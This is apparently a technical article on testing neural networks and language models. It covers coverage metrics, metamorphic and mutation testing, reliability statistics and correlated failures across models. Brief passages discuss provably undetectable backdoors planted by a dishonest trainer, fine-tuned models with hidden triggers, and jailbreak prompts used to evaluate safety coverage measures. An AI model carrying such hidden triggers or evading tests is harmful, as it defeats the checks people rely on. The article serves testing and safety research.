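Engineers don't test ordinary software exhaustively either. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible inputs, yet engineers trust it after a few dozen tests. They can see from the code that the same few steps handle nearly all numbers, so they try some typical values and concentrate on the largest and smallest ones, where the result might not fit into 64 bits.

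*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug. But anyone who reads the code can find the line that treats this number differently and test it directly.

A neural network's code performs the same multiplications and additions for almost any input. Special cases are handled somewhere in the weights rather than in separate lines of code. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input was enough to run 100 per cent of the code. A tester therefore can't learn from the code which inputs the network treats alike.

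Neural networks can treat similar inputs differently. In one example, a self-driving network correctly steered left at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

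A mathematical proof can sometimes cover untested inputs. For example, rotary encoding can be proved to depend only on the distance between tokens, although rounding in bfloat16 can break that result. Testing a random sample of inputs can support an estimate of how often a model fails, but it can't show that a particular untested input is safe.

### Testing combinations of a few conditions

Testers could use far fewer tests if failures usually depended on only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that most failures in several conventional systems depended on one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. This is the basis of combinatorial testing, which tries every combination of values for every pair or every triple of settings, but not every combination of all the settings.

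Take the BERT bug, which needed relative position encoding, an active cache and a text that arrived in instalments. Three on/off conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Relative positions | Cache | Text in instalments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, but the bug needs all three conditions on at once, so these tests would miss it. A different set of four tests that also covers every pair would catch it, because that set includes the case with all three on. Pairwise testing may catch some faults that depend on three conditions, but only by luck.

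The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. For 60 flags, ten tests can cover every pair of values, while covering every combination would take about 10¹⁸. This makes pairwise testing attractive for the software around a model. It can still miss a fault that also needs a particular prompt or a heavy load, because each combination of flags may be tested with only a few prompts.

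It is less clear whether the method works for faults in what a network has learned. If each position in a text counts as a condition with 200,000 possible values, covering the pairs at two positions takes at least 40 billion tests. We also don't know whether learned faults depend on few tokens. Glitch tokens cause failures on their own, and the unusual pairs that Jang and colleagues built involve two tokens, but models also failed maths problems placed in the middle of long inputs, with thousands of tokens of filler around them.

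However, the same failures look simpler if the tester chooses different conditions. Zhang and colleagues varied the position of the problem, the kind of filler and the length of the text, so the failures they found involved three conditions rather than thousands. Combinatorial testing could easily have found these failures if someone had thought of those conditions. But a text doesn't come with a list of settings, as ordinary software does, and the finding of Kuhn and colleagues can't supply one.

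### Judging the outputs

A test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is right. Human judgement is expensive and sometimes isn't enough. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security expert may be unable to tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

Differential testing compares a network with others trained for the same task, so testers don't need to know the correct answer in advance. If one network steers left and the others steer right on the same input, at least one of them is wrong. This method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share, and such mistakes are likely if they learned from similar data.

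Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a program that gives clearly different values for the two has a fault, and the tester can find it without knowing the correct value. For a language model, a tester could describe a loan applicant, ask whether the person qualifies, and then ask again with only the name changed. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Comparing BERT with and without its cache is another such test, as is the last-word check for faulty masks.

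The method depends on choosing a valid relation. Ren and colleagues avoided creating test inputs by swapping words, because "I saw a man with a telescope" doesn't mean the same as "I saw a telescope with a man". A model can also pass by making the same mistake twice, such as by wrongly rejecting the loan applicant under both names. Because the model's answers are sampled randomly, testers also have to repeat each question or compare probabilities.

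A computer can run the code that a model writes, but someone has to write the tests that judge it, and those tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model real reports of software problems and tests its repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also found many defective tests.

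The 59.4 per cent figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because flawed tests are one reason models often fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This compounds the problem, since a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

An oracle's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and the oracle catches every failure but also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good answers. Among 100,000 answers, it would reject 100 real failures and 999 good answers, so only about 9 per cent of the rejected answers would be real failures.

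*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant some faults that no efficient test that only queries the model will find. Accidental faults may be much easier to find because no one designed them to be hidden.

The argument against exhaustive testing therefore also applies to models that accept free text. Developers cannot be certain from testing that such a model has no errors, but they still have to decide which tests to run and when to stop.

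### Counting neurons

In ordinary software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because the statements that never ran are untested. High coverage is less informative, because a statement that works for one value can fail for another.

Because one input can run all of a network's code, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that computes one number within a layer. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test:

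neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

In most of the networks studied in the DeepXplore paper, a single input ran all the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons. The DeepXplore program starts with ordinary inputs and changes them step by step to activate more neurons and make similar networks give different outputs. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its inputs activated about a third more neurons than the same number of random ones.

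Later measures track each neuron's output in more detail. DeepGauge, a set of measures from 2018, records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that k-multisection coverage divides this range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, tests with outputs of 2.5 and 7.1 cover two of its ten sections. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range, such as 12. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) says that top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer at least once.

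Surprise adequacy compares the network's response to a test with its responses to the training data. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe the underlying idea as a belief that good tests should be surprising, in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. One version estimates how likely the response is, given the training data, and counts less likely responses as more surprising. A test suite scores higher when its inputs cover more degrees of surprise.

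### Full coverage and a wrong answer

A network with two neurons is enough to show what neuron coverage can miss. Suppose that the network has to tell faces from cars and receives two numbers, one for how clearly a picture shows a nose and one for how red it is. The neurons and the final score are:

h₁ = max(0, nose)

h₂ = max(0, red)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers "face" if the score is above 0 and "car" otherwise. A tester sets the threshold at 0.5 and tries two pictures.

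| Picture | Nose | Red | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | face |
| Red car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | car |
| Clown with a red nose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | car |

The first two pictures activate both neurons and get correct answers, so coverage is 100 per cent and every test passes. The network still mistakes the clown for a car. (Pei and colleagues used a red nose to illustrate an unlikely combination of active neurons that random tests would miss.)

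K-multisection coverage wouldn't help, because the clown gives each neuron an output of 1, which the earlier pictures had already produced. Adding the clown wouldn't raise any measure that scores neurons one at a time. It would raise a measure of combinations, because the two neurons were never active together in the earlier pictures. But combinations quickly become too numerous. If each neuron is either on or off, a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 34 million combinations of states for pairs and 92 billion for triples. Ren and colleagues excluded a measure of this kind from their experiments because it required too much computation.

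Nearly full coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost 100 per cent of neurons, and notes that networks still failed on other inputs. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the figure of less than 10 per cent for one input. When Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 texts through Llama 2, coverage was 96.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1 per cent with a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure means very little without its threshold.

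### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage measure can miss some faults and still be useful if test suites with higher coverage usually find more faults. Several studies from 2019 and 2020 found little evidence of this in image networks.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to cause an error. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found them throughout the finely divided space that such coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse. They argue that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial inputs, not from raising coverage. DeepXplore is open to this criticism because it was designed to increase both disagreement between models and coverage at the same time. Pei and colleagues, who developed DeepXplore, say themselves that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

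Dong and colleagues found that raising coverage didn't help make networks more robust. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-driven search. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, coverage rose but the networks' quality didn't. A standard gradient-based attack that ignores coverage also worked better than the coverage-driven search.

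Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the most negative result in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took the same kind of gradient attack and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. This is good evidence against maximising coverage but weaker evidence against using it to compare existing test suites, because adding a second objective to an attack usually makes it worse at the first.

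Defenders of coverage reply that different measures suit different purposes. Ming Yan and colleagues (2020) found that measures based on neurons and measures based on surprise complement each other, and identified situations where existing measures are useful. Others designed new measures, such as Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how the outputs of all the neurons in a layer vary together and so could in principle respond to the clown.

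But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises NLC because adding a test can lower the score. Suppose a neuron's outputs in two tests are 0 and 10, which gives a variance of 25. A third test with an output of 5 lowers the variance to 16.7, although the tester now has more evidence. A modified version ignores any test that would lower the score, but its final score then depends on the order of the tests. With the order 0, 10, 5, it ignores the 5 and ends at 25, while with 0, 5, 10, it keeps all three and ends at 16.7.

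### Coverage for language models

The older measures must be adapted for transformers, which process many tokens and have no obvious set of neurons. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps as neurons and averaged each one over all the tokens in a text. This average can hide a short spike. If a neuron's output is 10 at one token and 0 at 127 others, the average is about 0.08. Ren and colleagues also left out queries, keys and values, where many faults in attention code arise.

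One study tested seven coverage measures on models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, with 110 million to 7 billion weights. It started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. One experiment added 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model still got right, and another added 5,000 altered texts that it got wrong. If coverage responds to errors, it should rise much more in the second experiment.

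Coverage rose almost equally with harmless and harmful changes. On decoder models, the share of neurons whose output exceeded the recorded maximum rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.6 with the harmful ones. Across all the measures, harmful changes raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than harmless ones (the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32). Most of the differences were statistically significant, except those for the two versions of NLC, but they were so small that a tester could hardly use them.

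Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets, one larger than the other, of slightly altered copies of a few texts. On classification tasks, the measures ranked the three sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases. They also ranked sets correctly by the balance of categories in 30 of 33. Testers can use coverage to detect that a large test suite is repetitive, which they could not tell from the number of tests.

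They also used coverage to guide the search for failures. Their program changed texts at random, and when a new text raised coverage, the program kept it to change further. The table shows how many of 10,000 new texts made the model give a wrong answer, and how much time the coverage calculation added.

| Guidance | Wrong answers | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
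| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation (above the recorded maximum) | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be chance. The gain from all three together looks real, but it may not be worth the time. At the unguided rate, about 2,900 more random texts would also bring the total to 2,045. At 11 texts a second, a tester could run them within the 265 seconds, and small classifiers are usually faster than this.

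Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Jailbreaks activated clearly different neurons from ordinary prompts, and a detector based on these differences classified 93.61 per cent of prompts correctly. The detector is useful for recognising known attacks, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly someone has tested the model.

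Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to make coverage ignore everything except safety. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model, record its internal vectors and find the 64 directions in which these vectors vary most. For a new prompt x, they calculate how far its vector h(x) extends along direction vⱼ from the average μ₀ of the harmful prompts:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

The simplest RACC measure is the share of directions in which at least one test exceeds a threshold. Another counts pairs of directions that are active together. Because 64 directions form only 2,016 pairs, a form of combinatorial testing becomes feasible.

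Wei and colleagues started with harmful prompts from SorryBench, a safety benchmark, and enlarged the set in four ways. The table shows the average rise in coverage across three models.

| Prompts added | Five neuron-based measures | Six RACC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Other harmful prompts | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Rephrased copies | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |

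Harmless prompts raised the neuron-based scores more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. This makes sense if the scores are meant to measure general variety, because harmless prompts do make the set more varied. But the scores would badly mislead anyone who used them to judge a safety test.

RACC avoids this problem by measuring only directions derived from known harmful prompts. It can therefore show that a safety test misses part of a familiar area. But a latent fault with an unfamiliar trigger may barely register in any of the 64 directions, and RACC would then treat the test that exposed it as irrelevant.

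### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures more directly than coverage whether a test suite can find faults. Testers plant faults in the system, each creating an altered version called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

The face detector shows how mutation testing differs from coverage. Suppose a tester changes the 2 in the score to 0.5, so that the score is h₁ − 0.5h₂. The network still answers "face" for the ordinary face and "car" for the red car, so the two tests can't distinguish the mutant from the original. Neuron coverage was 100 per cent, but the surviving mutant shows that the tests don't determine how strongly red should count against a nose. Here the mutant is the better network, because it gives the clown a score of 0.5 and correctly answers "face". The tester still has to find the clown picture, but now has a reason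 to look for an input on which the two networks disagree.

Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If a test suite detects 80 of 100 planted faults and has found 12 real ones, there may have been about 15 real faults, with three still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. It would be far too low for latent faults that need a rare trigger, unless the testers planted faults of that kind too.

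Jahan and colleagues describe several versions of mutation testing for neural networks. DeepMutation and its successor alter a model's structure, training code or learned weights. DeepCrime inserts faults into the training code, trains the network several times and uses statistical tests to decide whether its behaviour has changed enough to matter. The repeated training is necessary because whether a fault looks harmful can depend on the random seed.

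Changing a large language model's finished weights takes much less computation than retraining it, but it is hard to produce informative mutants this way. Fault injection experiments showed that most random changes do little damage. No test can detect a mutant whose answers never differ from the original model's, while almost any test can detect one that has lost a super weight, because its performance collapses. Useful mutants fail only under particular conditions. Fine-tuning can create them, as it did for the models with hidden triggers in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, but each one requires a separate training run.

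Mutation testing is arguably a better measure of what testers care about than neuron coverage, because a mutant that survives is a fault the tests would have missed. But it tests only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Neuron coverage doesn't depend on choosing faults in advance, and it also helps identify repetitive tests, so neither method can fully replace the other.

### What larger models change

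Growth in model size affects these methods very differently.

| Method | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|
| Trying every text | No more texts unless the vocabulary or context grows, but each run costs more |
| Pairs of software settings | Same number of tests, but each run costs more |
| Metamorphic tests | Same number of tests, but each run costs more |
| Neuron coverage | Work grows in proportion to the number of neurons |
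| Ranges and surprise | As for neuron coverage, and the model must also process its training data |
| NLC | Doubling the width of a layer quadruples the size of its table |
| RACC | Still only 64 directions, but each run costs more |
| Mutation with retraining | Every mutant requires at least one larger training run |

Storage is already a problem at moderate size. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to save the internal states for 8,000 prompts, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. They ruled out measures that depend on ranges or surprise because these would require a pass through all the training data. Ren and colleagues calculated ranges for Llama 2 from much smaller, task-specific datasets. These datasets probably gave a poor picture of the model's normal behaviour, since 5,000 ordinary test texts pushed about 45 per cent of its neurons above the maximum of their calculated ranges.

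The measures worked about equally well on all the models Ren and colleagues compared, which had from 110 million to 7 billion weights. They were slightly worse at ranking test suites by variety on BERT, the smallest model, because its coverage was often already close to 100 per cent. The results don't extend to the largest current models, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

As models improve, the oracle problem also gets harder, because people give them tasks whose answers fewer experts can check. Metamorphic tests can help with such tasks. Unlike neuron coverage, they don't require access to the model's weights, so any user can run one by asking the same question in two ways and comparing the answers.

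## What a run of clean tests says about the failure rate

Testers who can't rule out every fault can still estimate how often the remaining ones will cause trouble. The residual failure rate is the probability that a system, after testing and repair, fails on an input drawn from its operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. If D(x) is the share of real inputs that are x, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on x, the rate is:

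r = Σₓ D(x) f(x)

Because the formula includes the profile, the same model can have different failure rates in a hospital and a games company. This is also true of ordinary software. *Software Reliability Theory* gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a stated time in a stated environment.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses almost the same formula for programs that always give the same output for the same input. It treats the random seed of a randomised program as one more input, and the same approach would also work for a language model's sampler. For a model on a busy server, the other requests in the batch would have to count as inputs too. Ray and Thakkar point out that a failing input proves only that the failure rate isn't zero, and that a search that finds no failing input doesn't give a rate. To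 get one, testers have to draw inputs at random from the profile and count the failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

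p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three. If n tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

| Clean tests | Failure rate below | Failures still possible in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
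| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower or even zero. "95 per cent confidence" means that if the failure rate were one in 10,000 or higher, at most 5 per cent of runs of 30,000 tests would be clean. The chance that this particular system has a failure rate below one in 10,000 isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely such a low rate was before any testing.

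A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 tests with one failure support only a bound of one in 6,300. Most benchmarks are far too small to support a low failure rate. A perfect score on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified would put the failure rate below 0.6 per cent, and one on the 50 problems that Zhang and colleagues used in each condition would put it below 6 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over the whole profile. A rate of one in 10,000 could come from mistakes scattered over all kinds of input, or from a latent fault whose trigger occurs in one query in 10,000 and causes a failure every time.

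### Why testing can't confirm extremely low rates

Civil aviation sets the best-known reliability target, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

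Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure on one copy, 114,000 years on ten copies, and 114 years on 10,000 copies. If the target were ten times less strict, at one failure in a billion hours, the average wait on one copy would still be 114,000 years. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

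These times depend on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs a second, as in flight control, and tests that run no faster than real use. If the system received one input an hour and each test still took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to about 32. Language models resemble the slower system because developers can run many prompts at once. At 1,000 prompts a second, three billion tests would take 35 days. But someone or something also has to judge the answers, and a person judging one a minute would need about 5,700 years.

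Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They generously assumed that this trend would continue. Developers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The likely reason is that frequent faults appear early and developers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study of large software systems by Adams, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about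 once in 5,000 years of execution. A thousand such faults would cause an error about every five years, so removing one of them would hardly change the average time between errors. But 5,000 years on one machine is only six months on 10,000 machines, so a fault that testers have almost no chance of seeing can still affect users of a popular product.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free run implies about the future. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

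t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. By the same reasoning, 30,000 clean tests give only an even chance that the next 30,000 will be clean, and about a 0.003 per cent chance that the next billion will be. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a system that fails once in 40,000 queries is well within the bound of one in 10,000 but still has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000.

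Safety engineers have responded partly by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection as well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

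### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian calculation combines the test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. But the conclusion may depend almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In the examples they tried, this person had to believe before the test that the chance was already at least 46 per cent, so the test raised it by at most four percentage points.

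Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this danger. The assessor doesn't have to specify a whole distribution of failure rates, which few people could justify in detail. It is enough to state one partial belief, such as a confidence θ that the rate is at most p₀. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. If the claim is that the rate is at most p*, where p* is higher than p₀, this distribution puts the confidence θ exactly at p₀ and all the remaining doubt just above p*. A system just above p* violates the claim but is the hardest kind of bad system to expose. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least:

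θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula to the claim that a system fails on at most one input in 10,000. The prior belief is that it fails on at most one in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

Good prior evidence therefore cuts the 30,000 tests that the rule of three requires by about three-quarters. Weak prior evidence raises the requirement above 30,000. With no prior evidence, the worst case is a system whose failure rate is just above the limit, and no clean run can rule that out.

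The starting confidence has to come from outside the method, possibly from the record of earlier products. If k earlier products from the same process all met the target, and the assessor knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (k + 1)/(k + 2). Eight successes would give 90 per cent. But a language model developer would have to show that each of eight earlier models failed on at most one input in 100,000, which by the rule of three takes about 300,000 clean tests per model. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones in the ways that affect reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of such similarity exists even for ordinary software.

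Proving a program correct on some of its inputs is stronger evidence than testing it on them. Ray and Thakkar describe a small safety monitor whose inputs are below 50 in 99.43 per cent of cases. A solver can prove the program correct on these, so only the other 0.57 per cent need testing. A thousand clean tests on the rest put the overall failure rate below about one in 58,000. Without the proof, showing this would take about 175,000 clean tests. Their tool finds such regions by following the branches in a program's code. This method wouldn't carry over directly to a neural network, because nearly all inputs take the same path through its code.

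### Testing the assumptions on a language model

The rule of three assumes independent tests, a known and stable usage profile, an unchanged system and a reliable way to judge results, all of which are hard to ensure with language models.

Test prompts often come from templates. A set of 30,000 prompts might come from 300 templates, each filled in with 100 different names or numbers. If the variants of a template nearly always pass or fail together, the developer has only about 300 independent tests, and the bound weakens from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Running the same prompt many times has a similar drawback, because the developer learns about that prompt and not about the profile.

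Restarting the count after each failure also makes the calculation unreliable. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000, and after every failure the developer makes a useless repair and starts counting again. On average, the developer will get a clean run of 30,000 after about 190,000 tests, although the model hasn't improved. A report of only the last run omits the earlier failures, which are also evidence about the failure rate.

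The mix of inputs a popular model receives is hard to know and changes over time. Take a model that fails on 1 per cent of medical questions and 0.01 per cent of all others. If medical questions make up 1 per cent of its use, it fails about once in 5,000 queries. If a hospital adopts it and the share of medical questions rises to 20 per cent, it fails about once in 480, even though its weights have not changed. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. This limit does not cover inputs that the model never received before, such as those that use a new feature. It also does not hold against attackers, who choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

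Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary software. An operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to use tests in an old environment to predict its reliability in a new one.

An update may invalidate the bound. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, so the only way to become confident in a repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure. Their argument is even stronger for fine-tuning, which can affect a model's response to any input. Changes to how a model is served can also invalidate the bound. For example, a routine change to load balancing made Anthropic's routing fault much more common.

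Developers can still use some of the old evidence if they run the old and new versions on the same prompts. The new failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus the share of inputs on which only the new version fails. Suppose the old bound is one in 10,000 and a comparison on 3,000 prompts finds no new failures. The comparison bounds the rate of new failures at one in 1,000, so the total is below 11 in 10,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. This is eleven times the old bound, and keeping it close to the old value would take about as many tests as the old bound required.

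A judge who misses failures makes a run look cleaner than it was. If the judge notices only 60 per cent of failures, 30,000 clean tests provide as much evidence as 18,000 with a perfect judge, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 6,000.

Using another model as the judge makes missed failures more likely, because the two models may share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

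### Do two systems fail together?

If one system fails on 1 per cent of inputs, adding a second looks like an easy way to get a much lower failure rate. If both fail at that rate and independently, they fail together on only one input in 10,000. When their results differ, the software can stop and alert an operator. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. With three systems, the software can use the result that the majority give.

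Unless their failures are independent, two systems that each fail on 1 per cent of inputs can fail together on anything from none of the inputs to 1 per cent of them.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

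Some students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that they studied one small problem and that their result doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless.

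Programs can fail together even if their authors share no particular misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, that each system fails on 10 per cent of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each system fails 1 per cent of the time overall. On a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they fail together on one input in 1,000 overall, ten times more often than the simple calculation predicts. If p(x) is the probability that a newly written system fails on input x, the general formula is:

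probability of joint failure = (average of p)² + variance of p

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

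Voting still reduced failures to about a third: a single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But the expected figure of 115 implies that groups of independent programs would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. *Modelling software design diversity*, an earlier review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also found clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

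The two teams disagree about what causes shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson believed that ambiguity caused none of the common faults they examined, although both teams used the same specification. The explanations overlap, since a clear passage can still be hard to implement.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore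 make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers. Some agreement may also come from errors in the answer key. The figures leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by dividing the number of questions where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. If two models each miss 20 questions, 12 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to nine of those 12, they agree on 75 per cent of their joint errors but score only 32 per cent (9 out of 28) on this measure.

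Confidence doesn't reliably identify the shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and the wrong answers they shared had high confidence scores. The sample is small, and not every comparison was statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that neither a consistent answer from one model nor agreement between models from different companies is enough to show that the answer is correct.

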